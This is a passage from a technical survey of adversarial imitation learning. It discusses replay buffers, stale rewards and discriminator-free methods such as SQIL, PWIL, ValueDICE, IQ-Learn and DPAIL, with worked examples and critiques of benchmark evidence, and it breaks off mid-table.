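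Omitting importance weights also changes the objective, because the discriminator's game is then balanced when the buffer as a whole matches the expert. If half of the buffer in the first example came from policies with a density of 0.05, the other half would need a density of 0.35 to bring the average to 0.2. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021) object to this kind of change in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, where they say that off-policy extensions can alter the original objective.

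The error fades if the policy stays the same and new data replace the old. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions from policies with a density of 0.05, and the policy then stays at 0.2. The logit falls from 1.39 to 0.47 after 50,000 new steps and reaches zero after 100,000. If the buffer instead starts with a million old transitions and never discards any, the logit is still 1.15 after 100,000 new steps. As a compromise, SAM uses fresh data for half of its negatives, so the logit is about 0.47 from the start.

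### How much old data the discriminator can use

In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off without importance weights. As the discriminator, they used a reward function trained to increase the gap between the expert's total reward and the average total reward of the N most recent policies. They proved that training still converges if N grows more slowly than √K, where K is the total number of updates.

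The argument depends on small policy updates. The algorithm penalizes each new policy for moving away from the last one, so consecutive policies differ by on the order of 1/√K. A policy from N updates ago therefore differs from the current one by at most about N/√K, which shrinks towards zero if N grows more slowly than √K. With large policy updates, the same buffer would be much more misleading.

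Their bound contains one error that grows in proportion to N, because older policies are less like the current one, and another that shrinks as 1/√N, because more data give better estimates. Balancing them gives, up to constants and logarithms,

N* = (S / (H·A·B))^(1/3),

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps per episode, A the number of actions and B the number of new episodes per update. Eight times as many states would double the best N. Longer episodes and more new data per update favour a shorter history.

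The experiments isolate the effect of the reward's training data, which DAC's comparison could not, because nothing else differed between versions, including the policy updates. In three empty grid rooms, training the reward on data from the last 32 policies let the learner match the expert after about 1,000 environment steps. With data from the current policy alone, the learner needed 10,000 steps to match the expert in the smallest room and still had not done so after 10,000 steps in the two larger rooms. With data from only the last four policies, learning was slower in larger rooms, and using more than 32 policies helped little.

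The formula explains this pattern but can't be used to choose N, because it gives a value below 1 for all three rooms when its hidden constants are left out. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with neural networks and ten seeds, every amount of reuse did better than no reuse. The best N differed between tasks without a clear pattern. Chen and colleagues also report that keeping data from all past policies works in practice, although their theorem does not cover it.

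A program can also reuse old data to train the discriminator while updating the policy only on new rollouts. *TAD* (2026) does this for robot policies that take images and instructions as input, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) does it for language models. This makes the reward more stable but saves fewer environment steps than DAC, because the policy still needs a new batch of rollouts for every update.

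Drawing negatives from the replay buffer also gives the discriminator more opportunity to overfit. *Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* (2021) uses spectral normalization for this reason, and Blondé and colleagues argue for gradient penalties.

### Stale rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the buffer stores each reward next to its transition, but in AIL a stored reward goes out of date as soon as the discriminator changes. In an earlier example, GAIL's reward for one state-action pair fell from 1.61 to 0.69 as the policy learned to match the expert. If a buffer held equal numbers of old and new copies of this pair with their original rewards, a critic trained on squared errors would learn the average, 1.15, which is wrong for the current discriminator.

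DAC avoids using outdated rewards by computing new ones for stored transitions whenever it draws a batch, which requires one extra pass through a small network. SAM's pseudocode stores the rewards with the transitions, but its equations for the critic use the current discriminator, and an implementation should follow the equations.

Recomputing rewards leaves the critic with value estimates based on the old rewards. Suppose the reward is 1.61 at every step and γ is 0.99, so the correct value is 161. If the reward drops to 0.69 everywhere, the correct value becomes 69. The critic's new target is 0.69 plus 0.99 times its old estimate, so one exact update of every state removes only 1% of the error. Halving the error takes 69 such updates, and the discriminator has usually changed again by then.

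Blondé and Kalousis reduced this delay by adding a second target to the critic's loss, which sums the rewards of several consecutive steps before using the critic's estimate. In the example, a ten-step target would halve the error in about seven rounds. But the intermediate actions came from older policies, so a very long target introduces a different error. In SAM, the longer targets improved stability and sample efficiency.

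Prioritized replay, by contrast, kept SAM from learning good policies consistently. This technique draws transitions more often if the critic's error on them is large. Blondé and Kalousis suspect that it oversamples transitions to which the discriminator has wrongly given a high reward. Uniform sampling is the safer default when the reward is learned.

### Stabilizing the critic by fixing the reward

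Sen and Bhatnagar replace the changing reward with fixed rewards of 0 for every expert transition and −ln 2 (about −0.69) for every transition from the policy's buffer. Their method needs no separate discriminator. This removes two sources of instability, since rewards no longer go stale and only two networks interact instead of three.

All rewards are zero or negative, so the total future reward Q should be too, and e^Q lies between 0 and 1. Sen and Bhatnagar treat e^Q as a probability and train the critic with an unusual loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the critic's probability and the one implied by its target. As in TD3, the target uses the lower of two critics' estimates, computed with slow-moving copies of the networks.

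They also change the policy to keep every action within the motors' limits. A policy that samples actions from a Gaussian distribution can choose a torque beyond a motor's limit. The environment then clips the torque, and the policy gets no useful gradient to learn where the limit is. Their policy instead takes random noise as an extra input and bounds its output with a tanh function.

With fixed rewards, what the critic learns still depends on the buffer. When the same pair occurs in both datasets, the critic has to fit both rewards. With equal batches and a squared-error loss, it would in effect learn from their average, −0.69·(1 − D*), where D* is the ideal discriminator's output for expert data against buffer data. In the first row of the table, D* is 0.8 and the average is −0.14. If the buffer matched the current policy, D* would be 0.5 and the average −0.35. The effective reward therefore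 still lags behind the policy, even though no discriminator is trained.

On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on uneven ground, the method reached a return of about 300 within 200,000 environment steps. This matched the expert's return, and the expert had trained for 5 million steps on the true reward. GAIL learned much more slowly and levelled off at a lower return.

This evidence is promising but limited. Sen and Bhatnagar tested one environment, used 100 demonstrations and compared their method only with on-policy GAIL. DAC would have been a more informative baseline, since it already has two critics, slow target networks and a replay buffer. Without that comparison or an ablation, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of fixed rewards from that of off-policy learning. The returns also varied a lot during training, and Sen and Bhatnagar suggest on-policy updates for the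 policy as a possible remedy.

Their pseudocode stores a flag for the end of an episode but never uses it in the critic's target. If an implementation sets the value after the end to zero, as is usual, the negative rewards may encourage the robot to fall early.

### Practising in a learned model

A learned model of the environment saves more steps by letting the policy train on predicted transitions. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the discriminator can score these transitions just as it scores real ones. V-MAIL, a 2021 method for learning from images, uses such a model to generate approximately on-policy rollouts. These rollouts come from the current policy, whereas the replay buffer holds data from older policies, but they contain the model's prediction errors.

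MB-AIL, the model-based method in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, needed far fewer real environment steps than the model-free OPT-AIL. Both had 64 demonstrations, and the results are averages over three seeds.

| Task | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 210,000 steps | about 60,000 steps | 3.5 times |
| Walker2d | about 320,000 steps | about 120,000 steps | 2.7 times |
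| Humanoid | about 220,000 steps | about 90,000 steps | 2.4 times |

MB-AIL's final returns were comparable to the best baseline's on Hopper and Walker2d and much higher on Humanoid. OPT-AIL also learns from past data, so MB-AIL's saving is in addition to what replay already provides.

Newer work tries to use the remaining real steps better. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) directs exploration towards transitions where the model is uncertain and the demonstrations suggest that accuracy matters. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) uses the model after training to search for ways to recover from the policy's own mistakes. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reduces interaction by pretraining the reward together with the policy.

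### Starting from the expert's states

Replay cannot provide data about states the policy has never reached. In a task with two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible action sequences. If only one of them leads to a reward, a policy that searches without guidance may have to try most of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proved that, in the worst case, standard methods need a number of environment steps that grows exponentially with episode length.

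Because the demonstrations already contain the states worth reaching, Swamy and colleagues start some practice episodes at a randomly chosen expert state. The policy only has to learn what to do from there, so the number of steps needed per iteration grows polynomially instead of exponentially. However, errors can compound quadratically with episode length because the policy gets less practice at reaching those states by itself.

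The practical method, FILTER, mixes resets with ordinary starts. A reset probability of 0.5 worked best for walking robots, which also have to learn how to start moving. For a four-legged robot in a large maze, where exploration is harder, a probability of 1 worked better. FILTER found good policies significantly faster than a strong adversarial baseline on four of five tasks. The baseline already used an off-policy learner and a gradient penalty, so resets helped beyond what those two techniques provide. However, the reported step counts cover only policy optimization and exclude the complete trajectories that both methods collected for the discriminator.

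Resetting to expert states requires a simulator that can start in any state, which rules out most physical robots. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the expert's data without resetting the real environment. Its model-free method, HyPE, trains the policy and critic on a mixture of expert and policy transitions, so the critic can assign high values to expert states before the policy has reached any of them. Its model-based method, HyPER, also trains a dynamics model on the mixture and resets to expert states inside that model.

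HyPE and HyPER both learned faster than FILTER and the other baselines on MuJoCo tasks with random disturbances, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. Ren and colleagues ran HyPER for 150,000 real steps and the model-free methods for a million. In the large maze, HyPER matched behavioural cloning with about a tenth of the real steps that HyPE with resets needed, and then surpassed cloning. HyPE without resets stayed below cloning.

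The maze results also weaken the case for resets, which were not enough on their own for this task. FILTER scored zero when its policy updates did not use expert actions. Ren and colleagues explain that the strongest maze results in the earlier FILTER paper had used them, although that paper did not say so explicitly.

Adding expert transitions to the learner's buffer is the simplest of these changes. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it made an off-policy method converge significantly faster on four MuJoCo tasks, where the policy reached 90% of expert performance after 700,000 to 1.5 million steps. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's recorded next action in the critic's target for expert transitions. Early in training, the expert's action gives a better estimate than the policy's own action,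 which may lead away from the expert's path.

The discriminator's negative examples must not include expert transitions. If expert transitions made up half of a shared buffer used for negatives, the ideal logit could never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even at pairs that the policy never visits. Storing expert and policy transitions in separate buffers prevents this, and the program can then mix them only when updating the policy and critic.

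## Methods that match the expert without a discriminator

Replay saves environment steps, but the discriminator and the policy still change in response to each other. Several methods try to match the expert's occupancy measure without this two-player game.

The game comes from the way AIL measures the gap between the expert and the policy. For a fixed policy, the gap is the largest value that

mean_E[r] − mean_π[r] − penalty(r)

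can reach over all reward functions r, where E stands for expert data and π for policy data. Different penalties give different divergences. The policy then minimizes what the reward maximizes, which makes imitation a saddle-point problem. A method can avoid this by fixing the reward in advance, by measuring the gap without a maximization, or by solving one side of the problem with a formula. Not every method with a reputation for being non-adversarial does so.

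### SQIL: constant rewards

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) replaces the learned reward with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert transition and 0 for every transition from the learner. It trains the learner with soft Q-learning, which fits a function Q(s, a) to estimate future reward plus a bonus for random behaviour. The value of a state is V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

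1. It draws half of each batch from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own data, and reduces the squared error between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state.
2. The policy acts in the environment, and the program stores the new transitions with a reward of 0.

As in HyPE, the policy can learn from expert states before it reaches any of them. High values spread backwards from these states to the actions that lead to them, so a policy that has drifted away learns to return.

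When the same state-action pair occurs in both halves of the batch, Q in effect learns from the average reward, as in Sen and Bhatnagar's method. For SQIL, this average equals the ideal discriminator's output, p/(p + b), where p is the expert's density and b is the density in the learner's data. SQIL trains only Q, so there is no saddle point. However, the effective reward for a pair falls from 1 when the learner has never visited it to 0.5 once the learner's data match the expert's. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping training when the squared error has converged, before this decay does harm.

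Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) object in *IQ-Learn* that SQIL gives the same state-action pair a reward of 0 or 1 depending on which dataset it was sampled from, which can cause numerical instability near convergence. There is also no proof that SQIL would match the expert's occupancy measure with unlimited demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues showed, however, that its gradient is close to that of behavioural cloning with a penalty on the rewards implied by Q. The two differ by a term for the value of the initial state. This term mattered on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where SQIL succeeded in 89% of episodes from an unfamiliar starting position and regularized behavioural cloning succeeded in 66%.

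The table gives average scores for car racing from images and success rates for Lunar Lander.

| Task | SQIL | GAIL | BC | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, usual start | 704 | −66 | 698 | 704 |
| Car racing, car turned sideways | 375 | −97 | −45 | 480 |
| Lunar Lander, usual start | 88% | 93% | 93% | 89% |
| Lunar Lander, new start | 89% | 67% | 7% | 93% |

SQIL's advantage appears when the learner starts in a state the expert never visited. In the racing task, GAIL scored about the same as a random policy even from the usual start, so the result is weaker evidence against GAIL than it seems and doesn't show how SQIL compares with a well-regularized discriminator.

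On three Atari games, SQIL beat a version of GAIL with absorbing states. But GAIL with its original, always positive reward matched SQIL on Space Invaders and beat it on Breakout, where staying alive is most of the task. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Humanoid, SQIL did about as well as GAIL. The robot comparison used SQIL's best ten consecutive training episodes and GAIL scores published by another group.

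SQIL's rewards are never negative, so one might also expect it to favour long episodes. Absorbing states cannot correct such a bias, because SQIL has no learned reward to assign to them. Reddy and colleagues saw no clear harm from the non-negative rewards, either in tasks that reward survival or in tasks that end with success, such as landing.

### PWIL: a reward from distances

Adversarial methods compute the Wasserstein distance by maximizing over functions with limited slope. The distance also has an older definition, as a minimum over all ways of pairing the points of the two distributions. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses this older definition. PWIL minimizes the distance over both the policy and the pairing, so there is no saddle point.

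The best pairing is known only at the end of an episode, but the policy needs a reward at every step. PWIL therefore pairs greedily. With D expert points and T steps per episode, each expert point can absorb a mass of 1/D, and each step of the policy has a mass of 1/T to deliver. The program sends this mass to the nearest expert point with room left. If that point fills up, the rest goes to the next nearest. The cost c of the step is the mass times the distance it travels, and the reward is

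r = 5·exp(−5·T·c/√d),

where d is the number of state and action dimensions.

Suppose that behaviour is a single number, the expert's two points are 0 and 0.6, and the policy visits 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Each expert point can receive a total weight of at most ½, and each policy step has a weight of ⅓.

| Step | Position | Where the mass goes | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | ⅓ to 0 | 0.067 | 1.84 |
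| 2 | 0.1 | ⅙ to 0, ⅙ to 0.6 | 0.100 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | ⅓ to 0.6 | 0.033 | 3.03 |

Step 2 is closer to an expert point than step 1 but gets a smaller reward, because step 1 has already used most of that point's capacity. PWIL uses this limit on capacity to make the policy cover the whole demonstration. When Dadashi and colleagues removed the limit, performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

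The greedy pairing gives a total distance of 0.200. The best pairing would split the mass of the step at 0.2 instead and give 0.167, so the greedy total is an upper bound on the true distance. In the experiments, the bound was close to the true distance.

PWIL computes each reward from the demonstrations and the current episode alone, so stored rewards don't become outdated as a discriminator's do. But the same state-action pair can get different rewards depending on what the policy did earlier in the episode. The critic doesn't take that history as input, so it can only learn an average over histories.

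The method also needs a suitable way to measure distance. Dadashi and colleagues divide each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Without this scaling, performance fell on every task except Hopper. For images, they first trained a network to place similar moments of different demonstrations close together. A simulated hand then learned to open a door consistently from 25 human demonstrations, without access to the expert's actions.

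"Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" compared its method, PWIL, with DAC on six MuJoCo tasks, using 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations, ten seeds and one million environment steps (2.5 million for Humanoid). It kept every twentieth transition, leaving about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration. PWIL's final returns were higher on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, similar on Walker2d and lower on Reacher. DAC learned faster on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. The gap was widest on Humanoid, where PWIL averaged over 7,000 points with one demonstration, while only seven of 729 DAC settings averaged more than 1,000.

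Part of this advantage may come from the replay buffer. PWIL's buffer started with 50,000 expert pairs, many of them duplicates, labelled with the maximum reward. Standard DAC does not add these pairs. Without them, PWIL's performance dropped significantly on Walker2d and Ant. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

PWIL can also label a fixed dataset with rewards, so the policy can learn without further interaction. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) found that this can work well but sometimes does much worse than the paper's own method, which uses a different distance and solves the pairing problem differently.

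### ValueDICE: one function for the density ratio and the value

DAC's discriminator compares the expert with the replay buffer instead of the current policy. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) addresses this problem with ValueDICE, which measures how far the current policy is from the expert without needing samples from that policy.

It writes the reverse KL divergence as the maximum over functions x of

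mean_π[x(s, a)] − ln mean_E[exp x(s, a)].

The best x is ln(q/p) plus a constant, where q is the policy's density, so x is the logit with its sign reversed. The first average still requires fresh policy data. To remove it, ValueDICE substitutes

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ·mean[ν(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in the next state. The discounted sum of x over an episode then collapses to the first value of ν. For example, if ν is 5, 3, 2 and then 0 along an episode and γ is 0.9, the sum is (5 − 2.7) + 0.9·(3 − 1.8) + 0.81·2 = 5. The objective becomes

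(1 − γ)·mean[ν(s₀, a₀)] − ln mean_E[exp(ν(s, a) − γ·mean[ν(s′, a′)])],

which needs only expert transitions and starting states. At the optimum, ν is the total future cost of the policy's deviations from the expert. It therefore does the work of both the discriminator and the critic.

ValueDICE still solves a saddle-point problem, since ν maximizes this objective and the policy minimizes it. The implementation alternates between updating ν and the policy, as GAIL does with its discriminator and policy, and puts a gradient penalty on ν. The ValueDICE paper calls the method adversarial, although Chirra and colleagues list it among non-adversarial methods.

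Its gradients are also biased when estimated from small batches, because the logarithm is outside the average. Suppose exp x is 1 for one expert sample and 9 for another. The gradient gives the second sample nine times as much weight if both are in the same batch, but equal weight if each is in a batch of its own. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the biased gradients worked well enough in their tests.

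With few demonstrations, they mix 10% of replay data into both the expert's and the policy's side of the comparison. A perfect match is still the only optimum because the same data appear on both sides. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object that this changes the original matching problem and argue that the substitution for x relies on an assumption about the data that rarely holds in training. Their alternative needs no replay data and recovered the expert's policy from a single demonstration.

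In experiments for D2-Imitation, another off-policy method, Sun and colleagues tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from policies trained by different reinforcement learning algorithms. ValueDICE's results depended on which algorithm had produced the demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

In its own paper, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every MuJoCo task with one demonstration, except Walker2d, where its final policy was slightly worse. With ten demonstrations it learned faster than DAC on all tasks, but behavioural cloning also reached the expert's level. GAIL made no progress within the same number of environment steps.

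### IQ-Learn: reading the policy and the reward from Q

IQ-Learn removes one of the two players by solving its part of the problem exactly. For any soft Q-function, a formula gives the best policy, exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and another gives the reward that Q implies:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

If Q is 2 for one action and 1 for the other, then V is ln(e² + e) ≈ 2.31, and the policy chooses the first action 73% of the time. If that action leads to a state with V = 1.5 and γ is 0.99, its implied reward is 2 − 1.485 = 0.515.

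Substituting both formulas into the saddle-point problem leaves a single maximization over Q:

mean_E[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ)·mean[V(s₀)],

with φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) in the version that Garg and colleagues used most. The first term raises the implied reward of expert transitions, and its squared part keeps that reward from growing without limit. The second lowers the values of starting states, which holds down the value of actions that the expert did not take.

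In practice, training on starting states alone led to overfitting. IQ-Learn therefore replaces the second term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over a batch that is half expert data and half policy data. The original term and this average are equal for data from any single policy, because of the cancellation that ValueDICE uses.

With a finite set of actions, the method has only one player. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective in this case has a single peak, provided φ never decreases. Their squared version does decrease once the implied reward exceeds 2α, and they acknowledge that the objective is less well behaved there. The proof also treats Q as a table whose values can be set independently, not as the output of a neural network.

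When a robot's actions are continuous, V becomes an integral that can't be computed exactly, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network with SAC. This makes training a saddle-point problem again, because the Q-network's updates raise the objective and the policy's updates lower it. IQ-Learn's policy moves toward a known best response, whereas ValueDICE's policy follows the local slope of the objective. Garg and colleagues argue that this difference makes IQ-Learn's updates converge where ValueDICE's can diverge.

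They compared the methods on five MuJoCo tasks with one demonstration.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker2d | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

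IQ-Learn came close to the expert on every task. With ten demonstrations, GAIL's return on Ant rose to 3,997, compared with 4,683 for IQ-Learn, but GAIL still failed on Humanoid, where it scored 372. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn's scores, normalized between random and expert play, were three to seven times as high as SQIL's. GAIL and ValueDICE remained near random after a million steps.

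The implied rewards also track the true rewards. On Hopper, their totals per episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the true returns, compared with 0.90 for GAIL's rewards and 0.72 for SQIL's. On Pong, the correlation fell to 0.67. But the implied rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, because V(s′) depends on where actions lead. Garg and colleagues note that they therefore can't simply be reused in a changed environment, as AIRL's rewards were meant to be.

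### LS-IQ: bounding the implied reward

The squared penalty in IQ-Learn's theory covers only expert data, so it barely limits the reward on state-action pairs that the expert rarely visits. With α = ½, the best reward for a fixed policy is 1 − q/p, where p and q are the expert's and the policy's densities at a given pair. This reward has no lower limit. *LS-IQ* (2023) applies the penalty to an even mixture of expert and policy data. With the same penalty weight, the best reward becomes 2(p − q)/(p + q), which lies between −2 and 2.

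| Penalty on | Ratio 4 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1/4 | Ratio 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data only | 0.75 | 0 | −3 | −99 |
| Mixture | 1.20 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.96 |

The ratios are the expert's density divided by the policy's. When the policy nearly matches the expert, the two rewards agree, but early in training the first gives very large negative rewards. The second equals 2(2D* − 1), so it has the same shape as the reward in Zhou and colleagues' analysis of regularized AIL. IQ-Learn's code had already extended the penalty to policy data for stability, so its theory did not describe the implemented version.

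*LS-IQ* corrects a bias in how IQ-Learn treats the end of an episode and clips the training targets for Q. It also sets a fixed Q target for expert samples and a fixed reward target for policy samples, the second of which brings it close to SQIL. IQ-Learn's policy update leaves out the penalty, so LS-IQ adds another critic to account for it. The method outperformed strong baselines, especially when the demonstrations contained no actions and a separate network had to predict the expert's action from two consecutive states.

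The fixed Q target introduces a bias of unknown size, and the paper does not explain why this heuristic matters so much for stability. Methods without a discriminator therefore still need tricks. Later work still adjusts this part of the method. For example, *RIZE* (2025) starts from IQ-Learn's implied reward and makes its regularization adaptive.

### Successor feature matching

In 2024, Jain and colleagues proposed successor feature matching, which does not learn a reward. It describes each state by a list of features, such as speed and height. A policy's successor features, ψ, are the discounted totals of these features over an episode. The policy learns to reduce the squared distance between its totals and the expert's.

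If the expert's feature totals are (10, 4) and the policy's are (6, 5), the gap is (4, −1). For a small policy update, reducing the squared distance is the same as maximizing a reward of 4 times the first feature, minus the second feature. As the policy improves, the gap and this reward both shrink.

Mathematically, there is still an adversary, because the length of the gap is the largest difference in total reward between the expert and the policy that any reward with feature weights of length 1 can produce. The weights that produce this difference point along the gap, so finding them requires no training. In the damped two-number game described earlier, this corresponds to setting y to its best value before every step of x, which removes the oscillation.

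The method needs an accurate estimate of ψ for the current policy, which a network must learn much as a critic learns values. It also matches behaviour only as far as the features describe it. For example, a robot that walks steadily and one that alternates between sprinting and standing still can have the same total for speed. But features of states can be computed without knowing the expert's actions.

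### Folding the policy into the discriminator

Adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF), a 2020 method, keeps the discriminator but removes the reinforcement learning step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues, in *DPAIL*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, explain it as follows. The discriminator is not a free network but a formula containing two policies:

D(τ) = P_new(τ) / (P_new(τ) + P_old(τ)).

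Here τ is a trajectory, P_old is its probability under the policy that collected the latest data, and P_new is its probability under the policy still in training. The environment's randomness cancels in the ratio P_new/P_old, so the ratio depends only on the action probabilities. If the new policy gives each of a trajectory's three actions a probability of 0.5 and the old one gives each 0.25, the ratio is 8 and D is 0.89.

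Training this discriminator with the usual cross-entropy loss updates the new policy. The loss is lowest when the new policy equals the expert's, whatever the old policy was. The program then collects data with the new policy and repeats the process. Training is still adversarial, but the policy is updated by copying the network that was just trained as part of the discriminator.

The formula works poorly on long trajectories. If the new policy makes every action in a 1,000-step demonstration 1% more likely than before, the logit is 9.95 and D is 0.99995. The classifier then has almost nothing to learn from that demonstration, though the policy has barely changed. Classifying shorter pieces of each trajectory reduces the problem.

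ASAF also requires exact action probabilities, which rules out diffusion policies. These policies produce actions by removing noise in many small steps and can represent several distinct behaviours. Choi and colleagues' DPAIL replaces the log probability ratio with a difference in prediction errors. On expert data, this difference grows when the new network predicts the added noise better than the old one. They derive this as a lower bound on ASAF's objective and conclude that each update improves that objective. The derivation is exact only if both networks perfectly reverse the noising process, so the guarantee is approximate for trained networks.

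Their demonstrations deliberately mix strategies, such as running forwards and backwards. The table gives scores relative to the expert for the robots and success rates for the mazes, averaged over five seeds. "Diffusion BC" is a diffusion policy trained by behavioural cloning.

| Task | GAIL | ASAF | Diffusion BC | DPAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 directions | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
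| Walker2d, 2 directions | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Ant, 4 directions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Ant, 8 goals | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Medium maze, 3 goals | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Large maze, 5 goals | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The scores count only the best-matched behaviour, so a policy can score well while leaving out the others. GAIL did this on HalfCheetah, where every run settled on one direction, while DPAIL used both.

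ASAF with an ordinary policy never beat GAIL here, so removing the reinforcement learning step was not enough. Much of DPAIL's gain comes from its diffusion policy, since cloning with a diffusion policy already beat GAIL on Ant with four directions and in the medium maze. The adversarial part helps most when demonstrations are scarce, but with 20 trajectories on Ant, diffusion cloning did about as well as DPAIL.

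DPAIL is also slower to run because every decision requires repeated denoising. Planning several actions at once reduces the delay, but scores fall as plans get longer and their predictions drift from what actually happens.

### How the claims have held up

Most of these papers report clearly better results than adversarial methods, but later assessments are less favourable. Chirra and colleagues describe the results of ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed, with AIL variants often doing as well or better. Garg and colleagues' original comparison already showed signs of this, with ValueDICE beating DAC on three tasks and losing on two, a weaker result than in the ValueDICE paper.

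Behavioural cloning baselines also vary widely. With ten demonstrations, Kostrikov and colleagues found that cloning could match the expert, while Garg and colleagues found that it scored 1,345 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,533. The experts and the code differed, so both results may be right, but a large lead over one group's baseline may not hold against another's. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) recommends trying non-adversarial methods first, though it tested none of the methods in this section.

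Chirra and colleagues also say these methods have limited flexibility, especially with state-only demonstrations and with reward shaping (adding hand-written terms to the reward). A GAIL discriminator can leave the action out of its input, but ValueDICE and the standard form of IQ-Learn use the expert's actions in their objectives.

Garg and colleagues developed a state-only version of their method. On Hopper it scored 2,507 points with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten. On Lunar Lander it scored only 20 points with one demonstration and 220 with ten. PWIL learned some useful behaviour without the expert's actions on all six of its tasks.

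The objection about reward shaping applies mainly to methods that never compute a reward during training. IQ-Learn's reward is a by-product of Q, so a designer has no obvious place to add a bonus for something like energy efficiency. PWIL and SQIL pass numerical rewards to a standard RL algorithm, so adding a term takes one line of code. The designer still has to weight the terms carefully, because SQIL's effective reward shrinks as imitation improves.

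### When to use which method

SQIL is the easiest method to try for anyone who already has working Q-learning or SAC code. It suits image-based tasks where a discriminator has failed to train, if someone can decide when to stop training.

PWIL works well when there are very few demonstrations and distances between states are meaningful, as they are for joint angles and positions. It suits raw images only if a good embedding is available. Pairing also takes more computation as the expert dataset grows.

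IQ-Learn is best justified when the set of actions is finite, because there is then no second player to train. For continuous control, LS-IQ is better justified, particularly if episodes can end early or the recordings lack actions. ValueDICE is harder to recommend because it still requires solving a saddle-point problem and its gradients are still biased.

DPAIL makes decisions more slowly, but it is worth using when the expert solves the task in several distinct ways and demonstrations are limited. With plenty of demonstrations, diffusion cloning, which is simpler, may do just as well.

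A regularized off-policy method such as DAC is still more flexible when the imitation reward has to be combined with a task reward, the expert's actions are missing, or there is no sensible distance between states.

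## What controlled comparisons say about implementation choices

In most comparisons in the AIL literature, the inventors of a new method ran the baselines themselves. The method and the baselines often differ in learner, network size and tuning as well as in the idea being tested, and Orsini and colleagues point out that papers may not mention some of these details. A controlled comparison runs many variants in one program, so a difference in scores has fewer possible causes.

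### One program, half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest such comparison for AIL. Their program had more than 50 adjustable choices, which covered most of DAC and AIRL, and they used it to train over 500,000 agents. Five of their ten tasks were the MuJoCo robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The other five used Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from people. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the learner saw only every 20th state-action pair.

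In their first sweep, Orsini and colleagues sampled 12,083 random configurations per task, choosing each setting independently. They then removed the options that had clearly done badly, including PPO, FAIRL's reward and small critics, and sampled 25,334 more configurations per task from the remaining options. Most of their conclusions come from this second sweep.

An agent's score was its average return over ten evaluations spread through training, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. An agent that jumps from 0 to the expert's level halfway through training scores about 0.5, so the measure favours fast learners. Comparisons between two options, such as two regularizers, used the 95th percentile of the scores with each. The chance that 13 random configurations all fall below that percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. The percentile is therefore roughly the score a practitioner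 could expect from the best of 13 tries, and an option that works only at a few rare settings will look poor.

The next table instead shows the 90th percentile and maximum of the configurations' returns at the end of training.

| Task | Top tenth, first sweep | Top tenth, second sweep | Best, first sweep | Best, second sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
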